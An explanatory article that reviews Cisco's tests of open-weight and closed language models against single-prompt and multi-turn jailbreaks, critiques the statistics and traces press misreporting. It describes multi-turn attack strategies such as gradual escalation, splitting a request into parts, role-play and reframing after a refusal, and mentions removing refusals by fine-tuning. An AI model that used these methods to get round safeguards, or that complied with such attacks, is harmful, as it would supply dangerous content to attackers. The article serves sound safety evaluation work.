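# Open-weight and closed AI models under multi-turn attack: what comparative studies show and cannot show

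## Open weights, closed models and attacks spread over a conversation

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons or writing malicious software. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something its safety training or its developer's policy should make it refuse. A single-turn attack consists of one prompt and one response. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the attempt over several exchanges and can react to the model's answers.

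Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep them on servers they control. Companies and governments disagree about how much danger publishing a model adds, and jailbreak statistics have become part of that argument.

### Weights and access to them

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its output is useful. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI, defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. A computer runs a model by doing arithmetic with the weights and the user's text, so anyone with a copy of the weights and strong enough hardware can run the model.

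An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, the first four of which usually count as closed. At the first level, no outsider can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through a single application, as with the image generator Midjourney. At the third, other programs can send it requests, as with Claude 4. At the fourth, which includes GPT-5, customers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights and behaviour change. The fifth level covers open-weight models such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. The last two levels add the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use.

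People often mistakenly call open-weight models "open source", which is a stricter term. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models but withholds the training code and attaches conditions to the licence. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* treats openness as a spectrum, because a developer can release or restrict each component separately.

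The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* lists several advantages of open weights: private hosting with no data flowing back to the provider, customisation, lower costs, and a foundation that the provider cannot change or shut down. A hospital could keep patient records on its own machines, and a small language community could adapt a model trained mainly on English. But users can also fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. If the developer finds a flaw, it cannot recall the model, because copies may already be on computers it doesn't know about.

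The operator of a closed service can add system-level safeguards, which are protections placed around the model. An input filter checks a message before the model processes it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The operator can also watch accounts for suspicious patterns, ban users, and roll out a fix to everybody at once. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has banned accounts that misused its models and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Developers combine system-level safeguards with safety training so that an attack can still be stopped if one of them fails. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

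A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can install the same filters. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a test of eight open-weight models by the networking company Cisco, advises companies to do so. But nobody can make a person who runs a private copy keep the filters on. Any published figure also depends on whether the testers attacked a bare model or a complete product. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Conley and Chang tested closed models without the content filters and standing instructions of a finished product, so their rates leave out much of the protection a closed service can add.

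### Refusal training and why a conversation can get around it

A model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. The developer then trains it on requests paired with suitable answers, which for some requests are refusals. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they write inputs designed to make the model fail and train it to handle them. In both open-weight and closed models, this training leaves a tendency in the weights to refuse certain requests. Whether the model refuses a new request depends on how well its training generalises to that request, because the model has no built-in list of forbidden sentences.

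Suppose a bookshop has trained a chatbot never to reveal the murderer in a new detective novel. When a customer asks for the murderer's name, the chatbot refuses. Another customer asks who the main characters are, then which of them were at dinner when the crime took place, and then which of the others had never met the victim. A helpful bookseller might answer any one of these questions, and the chatbot answers all three. Together, the answers leave only one suspect, so the chatbot has revealed the murderer even though this customer never asked for the name.

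Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, put the structure into a formula. At turn *t* the attacker sends a prompt *q*ₜ, and the model *M* produces the response

*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁),

where *H*ₜ₋₁ is the conversation history, meaning all earlier prompts and responses. In a single-turn attack the history is empty and the one prompt has to carry the whole request. In a conversation the request can lie partly in the history, and the history includes the model's own answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that many safety mechanisms are most reliable when harmful intent is explicit and confined to one turn. Early turns can set up a harmless context, and by the time the request becomes specific the model may already have accepted part of the framing.

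*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) offers some evidence for this from models' representations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers took conversations that had escalated gradually to a successful jailbreak and varied how many of the final turns the model received. When the model received the full conversation, its representation of the harmful answer was closer to those of harmless text than to those of harmful text. The researchers call this a possible explanation, which seems right, because finding where the representation lies does not establish that its position causes the model to comply.

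*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared the two formats directly, using requests that an attacker could enter either all at once or in pieces, with the harm hidden in each piece. The difference in successful attacks between the formats reached 50% for some models of that time. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, includes a similar comparison over the same harmful goals. In the five categories where single prompts worked least well, six-turn conversations raised success by up to 44.8%. This may overstate the advantage of conversations, because the researchers grouped them by the number of turns that a successful jailbreak had required.

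Unlike a single prompt, a longer conversation also lets the attacker see which approaches fail and try others. Part of the advantage of multi-turn attacks may therefore come from persistence and feedback rather than from combining harmless pieces into a harmful request.

### Five families of strategy

Both Cisco tests sort multi-turn attacks into the same five families:

- Gradual escalation, often under the name Crescendo: the conversation starts on harmless ground and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps.
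- Splitting a request into parts: the attacker asks for pieces that look innocent separately and puts them together afterwards.
- Role-play: the attacker gives the model a character or a scene in which the forbidden answer seems to belong.
- Ambiguity: the attacker words the request so that its purpose stays unclear.
- Reframing after a refusal: the attacker presents the refused request again under a different description.

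The bookshop customer split her request into parts and also moved from general questions to more telling ones, which is a mild form of escalation. Real attacks combine techniques in the same way, so a success rate for "role-play" is best read as the rate for conversations in which the attacker set out to use role-play.

### Attack success rates, ratios and gaps

These studies usually measure the attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. If a team makes 200 attacks and 30 are judged successful, the ASR is 15%.

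The judge is the person or model that decides which responses count as successes. In large automated tests, the judge is often a language model, and another language model, the attacker model, often writes the prompts. A stricter judge that requires a complete and usable answer might accept only 18 of the same 200 responses instead of 30. The ASR would then be 9%, even though the tested model's behavior had not changed.

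The rate also depends on the attack budget, which is the number of turns, retries and restarts the attacker may use. The Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* says that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have 10 attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 6.7% chance per attempt would produce that result, since 1 − 0.933¹⁰ is about 0.5. Real attempts are less uniform, but the same model could still have a success rate of 7% under one budget and 50% under another. Researchers record such choices in a threat model, a statement of who attacks, with what access and resources, and for what goal.

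A rise in ASR is commonly expressed as a ratio or as a gap in percentage points, and the two can give opposite impressions. A rise from 5% to 20% is fourfold, or 15 points, while a rise from 60% to 90% is only 1.5-fold, but 30 points. The ratio depends heavily on the starting rate, since an ASR of 5% could in principle rise twentyfold but one of 60% cannot even double. The ratio also changes if one counts refusals instead of successes. Refusals fall by about a sixth in the first example (from 95% to 80%) and by three quarters in the second (from 40% to 10%). The gap in points is the same either way.

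The reversal occurs in real data too. Conley and Chang report that the attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a ninefold increase of about 22 points. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, a fourfold increase of about 55 points. GPT-5.4 has the larger ratio, yet far more of the multi-turn attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. Readers need both rates to see how often attacks on a model succeed.

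### Two comparisons that readers confuse

Studies can compare how often multi-turn and single-turn attacks succeed on the same models, or how often attacks succeed on open-weight and closed models. The best-known figure in this field, "2x to 10x", is a comparison of the first kind. Chang and colleagues obtained it by comparing multi-turn with single-turn success rates, all on open-weight models.

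Invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose a team tests only open-weight models and gets these results:

| | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 15% | 60% |
| Closed models | not tested | not tested |

In the top row, the conversations succeeded four times as often as the single prompts. Comparing open with closed models would also require figures for the lower row, which is empty. If those figures were 3% and 12%, closed models would be much harder to jailbreak than open ones. If they were 20% and 80%, closed models would be easier to jailbreak. The rise would be fourfold in both cases. A study of open-weight models alone can therefore compare multi-turn with single-turn attacks, but not open models with closed ones, however large its ratio.

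IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) reported that Cisco's test had shown open-weight models to be "especially susceptible" to multi-turn attacks. The test included no closed models, so it could not show whether open-weight models were more susceptible than closed ones. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reported that Cisco's researchers later tested closed models and found them weak against multi-turn attacks too.

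The headline of the CBS News article directly compares open and closed models. The article supports the comparison largely by pointing out that people who hold the weights can easily remove safeguards and that private copies are hard to oversee. These differences are real, but they are not evidence that an open-weight model is easier to persuade through conversation. The article also describes how the security company Mindgard jailbroke one open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, over a week. Without the same effort against a closed model, that case cannot show which kind is weaker.

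Filling in the lower row would require a test that uses the same attacks, judge and budget for both kinds of model. Such tests exist for related problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker by the safety company Gray Swan in which open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation, including by instructions hidden in material they process. Even a full table would not show what caused any difference, because the models also differ in size, age and developer.

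Most conversational tests don't use the open weights. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send text and read the replies, and Chang and colleagues also ran a black-box test. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude attacks that rely on access to the weights because these require a different setup. An open-weight model could therefore do well in every conversation even if someone who downloads it could easily train the refusals away.

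## The automated test of eight open-weight models

In November 2025, Cisco published *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, the source of the "2x to 10x" figure. Chang and colleagues ran the test with AI Validation, a Cisco product that automatically sends attacks to a language model and counts how many succeed. Four of the eight models came from American developers (Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), three from Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI) and one from the French company Mistral.

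### How the test worked

In the single-turn part, each model received 1,024 prompts, each with no follow-up. The team drew them at random from a private Cisco database, while trying to balance the kinds of harm and the attack techniques. For example, 65 were requests for malicious code, and 21 used "complex jailbreaks", which hide a request under several layers of disguise or reasoning.

The multi-turn part used 96 malicious intents, such as stealing data or spreading misinformation. For each intent, the team used all five families of strategy, from gradual escalation to reframing after a refusal. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, wrote the attacker's side and could read each answer before writing the next prompt. The conversations averaged 5 to 10 turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each conversation had achieved the malicious intent.

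A model failed if it produced harmful content, revealed private information such as its hidden instructions, or got around a restriction meant to prevent misuse. It passed if it refused, turned the request into something harmless, or otherwise kept within its limits.

### Results

The first two columns of figures below come from Chang and colleagues. The gaps and ratios follow from them by arithmetic.

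| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 70.8 | 4.2 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 70.3 | 5.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 73.5 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 61.6 | 4.4 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 47.9 | 8.5 |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 40.9 | 6.5 |
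| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 33.3 | 6.2 |
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% | 51.1 | 4.9 |

Conversations succeeded more often than single prompts against every model, and against seven of the eight the rise was at least 33 points.

The ratios run from 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4. The "2x" at the lower end is therefore Gemma's figure rounded up, but no model reaches the "10x" at the upper end. The nearest result in the paper is for a single strategy, reframing after a refusal, which succeeded 60.71% of the time against Phi-4, or 9.6 times that model's single-turn rate. Chang and colleagues don't show how they calculated the 10x figure.

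Phi-4's ratio is also sensitive to small changes, because its single-turn rate comes from only 65 successes in 1,024 prompts. With ten fewer of those successes, the ratio would have been 10.1. "About five times, on average" would describe the table better than a range whose upper end depends on so few cases.

The choice of strategy made little difference overall. Averaged over the eight models, success ranged from 61.7% for role-play to 65.7% for ambiguity. Success varied far more between models, with role-play working 19.80% of the time against Gemma and 92.44% against Mistral Large-2. Reframing was the least successful of the five strategies against Mistral Large-2, Llama and Qwen, but the most successful against Phi-4, GPT-OSS and Gemma. This may be because reframing depends on the model first refusing, and the last three models refuse more often.

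Chang and colleagues also divide the results into 102 narrow harm categories and describe attack success in the top 15 as alarmingly high. According to VentureBeat, the highest average was 38.8%, for running malicious computer infrastructure. That is well below the 64.21% average for conversations, so the ranking must be based largely on the single prompts. The 1,024 prompts come to about ten per category for each model, which is too few to judge with much confidence how one model handles one kind of harm.

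### Limits of the design

Chang and colleagues took the single prompts from a database and the conversational goals from a separate list of 96 intents, so the two sets made different requests. A difference in success between them can therefore come from the number of turns, the requests themselves, or the quality of the attacks in each set.

If half of the single prompts used well-known tricks that work 2% of the time and the other half used newer ones that work 24% of the time, the average would be 13%, about what Cisco found. Using only the newer tricks would then have raised the single-turn rate to 24% and lowered the average ratio from 4.9 to 2.7, with no change in the models or the conversations.

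These numbers are invented, but the concern is realistic. Cisco later launched a leaderboard on which many of the prompt templates disguise a request with ciphers or odd characters, while the conversational strategies use ordinary language. If the 2025 database had a similar mix, the test compared different kinds of attack as well as different lengths. The attacker in the conversations could also adapt to each answer, while the single prompts were fixed in advance. The study therefore cannot show how much of the rise the extra turns caused.

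The paper also leaves unclear how many conversations its results are based on. It reports a total of 499 "across all models", or about 62 per model. But 96 intents with five strategies each require at least 480 conversations per model, or 3,840 for all eight. The 499 may be the number per model, in which case the paper's wording is a mistake.

The published percentages do not settle the matter. All eight single-turn rates match whole numbers of successes out of 1,024. But Llama's multi-turn rate of 87.02% does not match any whole number of successes out of 499, since 434 would give 86.97% and 435 would give 87.17%. The rate does not fit 480 conversations either, and Mistral's 92.78% does not fit 62. Some conversations may have been left out of the count, or the team may have counted something other than whole conversations. In their later study of closed models, Conley and Chang counted about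 4.8 attacks per conversation, so the team has not always used "conversation" to mean a single attack.

The number of conversations per model matters because smaller samples have larger random errors. With 62 conversations per model, a success rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. The difference between GPT-OSS-20b and Phi-4 could then be due to chance, and so could Gemma's rise from 15% to 26%. With 480 conversations, the margin would be about 4.5 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain either result. The rises for the other seven models would be too large to attribute to chance with either sample size.

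GPT-3.5 Turbo was both attacker and judge in the conversations. Chang and colleagues present this as a way to keep the assessment objective and consistent, and all eight models did face the same attacker and judge. But if GPT-3.5 Turbo misunderstands what a harmful goal requires, it may write a weak attack and then accept a useless answer as a success. A stronger attacker might have raised the rates and a stricter judge might have lowered them, so the direction of the overall error is unknown. The paper reports no human check of the verdicts. It also names the judge only for the conversations, so it is unclear whether the same model scored the single prompts.

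According to the disclaimer, the results may include false positives and false negatives, and repeating the test might not produce identical outcomes. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Chang and colleagues report no repeat runs or margins of error. Their suggestions for further research include sending each prompt three or five times and raising the number of prompts to 4,096, which would halve the random error in the single-turn rates.

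OpenAI's own jailbreak tests of GPT-OSS-20b provide one outside comparison. Refusal rates ranged from 96.0% to 98.2%, so 1.8% to 4.0% of the attacks succeeded. Cisco's single-turn rate of 6.35% is reasonably close, but this agreement does not support its multi-turn rate of 39.66%, which is about ten times the highest failure rate OpenAI found.

### Developers' priorities or model size

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the priorities of the companies that made them. They say companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba concentrate on capability and expect whoever deploys the model to add protections, while Google and OpenAI put more work into safety before release. They base this on the companies' own documents. Meta tells developers that they are "in the driver seat" on safety, and Mistral acknowledges that Large-2 has no moderation mechanisms. They add that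 the technical reports of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral do not discuss safety or security.

The explanation fits the extremes of the table, where Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek have the four largest gaps and Google and OpenAI have the two smallest, but it fits less well in between. Chang and colleagues list Microsoft, along with Google, OpenAI and Meta, among the developers whose documents describe steps against malicious fine-tuning. Yet Microsoft's Phi-4 has a gap of 48 points and the highest ratio. Meta appears both on that list and among the companies that put capability first. With only eight developers and no stated rule for sorting them, it is easy to find a description of each company that matches its result.

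A company's statements about safety are also a poor measure of how it trained a model. Chang and colleagues had no figures for how much safety training each model received or how much of that training used conversations. They write in the executive summary that alignment strategies, the ways developers train models to behave as intended, "may factor into" resistance, but in a heading in the findings they write that the approach to alignment "drives" the gaps. Writing about closed models in May 2026, the same team called the relationship a correlation, and Cisco published their conclusion that multi-turn weakness is not an artifact of "capability-first development". Developers' priorities could still affect the size of the weakness, but the 2025 data cannot show that they do.

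Model size is an alternative explanation. Gemma-3-1B-IT, the most resistant model in the conversations, has only one billion parameters, or weights. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation, or fail to combine information that the attacker has spread over several turns. It may also try to comply but produce an answer too poor to count as a successful attack. The definitions of "pass" and "fail" have no separate category for a failed attempt at a harmful task, so incompetence could look like resistance.

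Gemma's single-turn results give some support to this reading. Its rate of 15.33% is higher than that of Qwen3-32B, which Chang and colleagues treat as an example of putting capability first. In their breakdown by technique, attacks that manipulate the context of a request succeeded against Gemma 33.7% of the time, compared with 35.8% for Mistral Large-2 and 5.1% for GPT-OSS-20b. If careful safety training explained Gemma's low multi-turn rate, it would probably have given more protection against single prompts too. But Gemma gave answers that counted as harmful to 157 single prompts, so it was not simply too weak to produce them. Google may also have trained it specifically to resist multi-turn attacks.

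Four of the eight models carry their size in their names, in billions of parameters:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Multi-turn ASR | How Chang and colleagues describe the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 1 | 25.86% | Stronger on safety |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 20 | 39.66% | Stronger on safety |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 86.18% | Capability first |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 87.02% | Capability first |

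Across the four models, the success rate rises with each increase in size. Four models would fall into that order by chance one time in 24, so this is only weak evidence that size matters. The two smaller models also come from developers that Chang and colleagues consider stronger on safety, and the two larger ones from developers that they say put capability first. The results therefore fit an explanation based on size and one based on developer priorities equally well. The other four models do not help separate the two explanations, because they differ from one another in developer, training and design at the same time.

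Evidence from other tests is mixed. The *Gemma 3 12B Risk Report* (2025), from Lakera, another AI security company, gave a larger model in Google's Gemma 3 family an overall risk score of 83.96, where higher scores mean greater risk. This suggests Google's safety training does not protect every Gemma model, but Lakera used different attacks and tested the model inside a range of applications. Size may matter in some model families and not in others. In the Cisco team's later test of closed models, multi-turn attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, half as often as against the full version. Among the Claude 4.5 models, attacks succeeded slightly more often against Haiku, the smallest, than against the larger models.

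A better test would compare models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Chang and colleagues propose this, with Llama and GPT-OSS as examples. Cisco's leaderboard now includes conversational tests of Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and of Llama models with 1 to 405 billion. A large Gemma that resisted multi-turn attacks well would support Chang and colleagues' explanation, while a small Llama that did so would support size as the explanation. The leaderboard does not include the one-billion-parameter Gemma, so the most striking result of 2025 would still have to be tested separately.

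### Cisco's commercial interest

Cisco sells AI Validation, the product that produced these results, as part of AI Defense, a set of tools for companies that use language models. The study recommends the kinds of protection that companies like Cisco sell. Its list of best practices includes third-party guardrails, which are filters and monitors around a model. According to its disclaimer, the findings are meant to highlight, among other things, "the value of professional AI security solutions". In its summary of the study, Cisco tells organisations that they must consider "advanced AI security solutions".

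The link between research and sales has continued. The study's lead author, Amy Chang, later co-wrote a product announcement, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026). Red teaming, the service that the 2025 study demonstrated, means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The company that ran the test sells security products and benefits from large numbers, and it chose the prompts, the judge and the headline ratio. This does not make the figures wrong. Such companies have the tools and staff for large tests, and the advice to put filters around a bare model is sensible whoever gives it. But because the prompt database is private, outsiders cannot repeat the test or check whether the single prompts were a fair match for the conversations.

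Cisco has reasons not to discourage open release. It publishes open-weight models, including Foundation-Sec-8B, for cybersecurity work. *Cisco's tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini* (Constantin, 2026) describes another Cisco family, Antares, which looks for flaws in software on the user's own machines. Cisco also has more to gain from companies that adopt open-weight models and buy protection for them than from companies that avoid them. Chang and colleagues state that they do not discourage investment in open models.

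### How the figures travelled

VentureBeat reported that attack success rates "climb from 13% to 92%" when attackers keep talking. The 13% is the single-turn average for all eight models, but the 92% is the multi-turn rate for Mistral Large-2 alone, the highest in the table. The average rose 4.9-fold, from 13% to 64%, and Mistral's rate rose 4.2-fold, from 22% to 93%, whereas VentureBeat's figures imply a sevenfold rise. The article also described Mistral's multi-turn rate as "up 21.97%" from single-turn attacks, but 21.97% is the single-turn rate, and the rise was 70.8 percentage points.

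Infosecurity Magazine's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Weaknesses in Open-Weight LLM Models* also applied the worst result to other models, reporting success rates above 90% "against most tested defenses". Only one of the eight models had a rate above 90%, and Cisco tested the models without added defences. The phrase closely resembles a finding by Milad Nasr and colleagues, which Chang and colleagues cite, that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 defences, so the magazine may have merged the two studies.

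Other reports turned the authors' inference into a finding. ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’* explained the differences between models by how much their developers had focused on alignment or capability, without mentioning size. It also stated that Gemma and Mistral had the highest single-turn rates. Mistral did, but Gemma came fourth, behind DeepSeek and Llama. The mistake hides that Gemma was unremarkable against single prompts and stood out only in the conversations.

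Some news coverage went beyond the study's results. Computer Weekly's headline, *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, applied them to popular language models in general, although the article's first sentence limited them to open-weight ones. Hackread's *Cisco Report Warns of Major Security Gaps in Open-Weight AI Models* began with the idea that attackers follow when companies "open doors" to their models. This suggests that openness caused the weakness, which the study could not establish because it tested no closed models.

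CFO Dive correctly described the figure as a comparison of multi-turn with single-turn attacks, but it too repeated the "10x" claim, which Cisco's table does not support.

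## The same team's test of fifteen closed models

In May 2026, Cisco published *Proprietary Problems*, in which Conley and Chang attacked 15 closed models with single prompts and conversations. Their results add the closed-model figures missing from the 2025 study of open-weight models, but the two tests differed in several known ways and perhaps in others.

### How the test worked

Anthropic made five of the models, OpenAI four, Amazon three and Google one. The other two entries are xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and with it off. Each of the 15 entries received 2,006 single prompts. The team also made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per entry. The main results cover the same five families of strategy as in 2025.

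The team chose prompts that covered many kinds of harm but favoured those with high success rates. Conley and Chang warn that the results describe this set of prompts, not how common successful attacks are in the real world. The harms also differ in seriousness. Among the single prompts, the most successful types of content were hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialised advice (23.18%), so some of the counted successes may have involved only swearing.

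Conley and Chang do not name the attacker model or the judge. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing data and did not recheck them. They consider it outside the scope of their report to say how many labels came from people rather than software, or how often the labellers agreed.

The tests used bare models, but testers cannot always be sure they have removed every filter from a closed model. Cisco warns on its public leaderboard that some cloud providers apply content filters that nobody can switch off. If that happened in this test, some of the closed models' resistance came from filters rather than from the models.

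### Results

Multi-turn attacks succeeded least often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite (7.89%) and most often against Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning (88.30%). The table below shows 10 of the 15 entries. Most of the rates come from Conley and Chang. The single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026), and the one for Nova Lite is calculated from the published gap between its single-turn and multi-turn rates.

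| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.3 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.5 | 1.8 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.1 | 0.5 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.9 | 9.0 |
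| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +9.0 | 5.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.2 | 0.2 |

The remaining five, three Claude models and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, all had multi-turn rates between 12% and 14%.

A company that chooses a model by its single-turn attack success rate could easily choose badly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 resisted single-prompt attacks almost equally well, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Pro had a lower single-turn rate than Grok with reasoning on, yet its multi-turn rate was 30 percentage points higher.

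Success rates fell for all three Nova models, as SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reported. SiliconANGLE incorrectly wrote that success rates climb sharply across every model.

The Nova models' better results in conversation must come from differences between the two parts of the test other than the number of turns, such as what the attacks asked for, how they were worded, or how the judge scored the answers. An attacker with several turns can always open with the single prompt and carry on if it fails, so a longer conversation offers at least as many chances of success. The most successful single-turn template, which Cisco calls "Imposter AI", worked 37.50% of the time across all models. The Nova models may be weak against templates of this kind, which the conversational attacker may never have tried.

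For the Nova models, these differences lowered the rate by at least 26 to 35 points. They probably raised or lowered the other models' rates too. GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% to 24.68% therefore shows that single prompts are a poor guide to how the model behaves in conversation, but not how much the conversation itself contributed.

Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose single-turn and multi-turn failure rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. This rule flags eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which resisted multi-turn attacks better than any other. It would not flag a model that failed 80% of the time in both tests. The multi-turn rate would be a better trigger for a review.

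As in 2025, attack success depended much more on the model than on the strategy. Across all models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. For every strategy, the rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Role-play had been the least successful strategy against the open-weight models, though only by a few percentage points.

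### Grok's reasoning mode

In a reasoning mode, a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.30% of the time with this mode off and 43.47% of the time with it on, a drop of 44.83 points. The success rate for single-turn attacks fell by about 10 points.

The comparison of Grok with reasoning on and off is the cleanest in the study, because the model and the prompt bank stayed the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers* reported the result backwards, claiming that Grok became much more vulnerable when reasoning was on.

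The intermediate steps may help the model detect where a conversation is heading, which would explain why the setting made more difference in conversations than against single prompts. But Conley and Chang did not test this explanation. They also compared the two settings on only one model, so reasoning may protect other models less or not at all.

The result matters to anyone who uses Grok through another company's app, because that company chooses the setting and users may not know which one it chose. Cisco knows of no public benchmark or developer documentation that captures a difference this large. Cisco suggests that developers publish the safety effects of such settings along with their capability scores.

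### How precise the rates are

Conley and Chang calculate approximate 95% margins of error with a standard formula:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the attack success rate and *n* is the number of attacks. For a rate of 25% and 466 attacks, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 466), or about 3.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4's measured rate of 24.68% would then be compatible with a true rate between about 21% and 29%.

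The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. But the 466 attacks on each model belong to only about 97 conversations, an average of 4.8 in each. Conley and Chang do not explain exactly how the attacks in a conversation are related. The numbers would fit a design in which each conversation has one harmful goal and each attack applies one of the five strategies to it.

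Attacks on the same goal would tend to have the same result. If a developer has trained its model thoroughly to refuse help with murder, the model will probably refuse all five attacks on that goal, and the last four will add little information. In the extreme case, every attack within a conversation would have the same outcome, and the test would produce only 97 independent results per model. The margin of error would then be 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 97), or about 8.6 points, and GPT-5.4's true rate could be from about 16% to 33%.

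The real margin probably lies between these two figures. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent results as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of attacks in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 4.8 attacks per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the 466 attacks carry as much information as about 161 independent ones, and the margin is 6.7 points. Cisco would have to publish the individual results for anyone else to calculate the actual correlation.

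The main contrasts are large enough to hold even with the widest margins of error. These include GPT-5.4's rise, the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude models, and the effect of Grok's reasoning mode.

Smaller differences are less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 had a multi-turn rate 5 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but this does not establish that Anthropic's newer model was less safe. The margin of error for the difference would be 4.4 points if all the attacks were independent, making chance an unlikely explanation, but nearly 10 points if only the conversations were independent, in which case chance could explain it. Comparing the two models goal by goal would be more precise, but the published totals do not allow it.

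### The two Cisco studies side by side

Counting each model equally, the average multi-turn rate was 64.21% for the eight open-weight models and 27.53% for the 15 closed entries. It would be easy to conclude that open-weight models are more than twice as easy to jailbreak through conversation. But the two averages come from different tests:

| | Open-weight test (2025) | Closed test (2026) |
|---|---|---|
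| Entries | 8, from 8 developers | 15, from 5 developers |
| Single prompts per model | 1,024 | 2,006 |
| Choice of single prompts | Random, from a private database | Selected, partly for high success rates |
| Attacker and judge in conversations | GPT-3.5 Turbo for both | Not named |
| Unit for multi-turn success | Conversation | Attack, with about 4.8 per conversation |
| Average single-turn ASR | 13.1% | At least 17.5% |
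| Average multi-turn ASR | 64.2% | 27.5% |
| Range of multi-turn ASR | 25.9% to 92.8% | 7.9% to 88.3% |

The multi-turn rates of the closed and open-weight models overlap widely. Grok without reasoning had a higher rate than seven of the eight open-weight models, and Gemini 3 Pro had a higher rate than four of them. But ten of the closed entries had lower rates than Gemma, the most resistant open-weight model.

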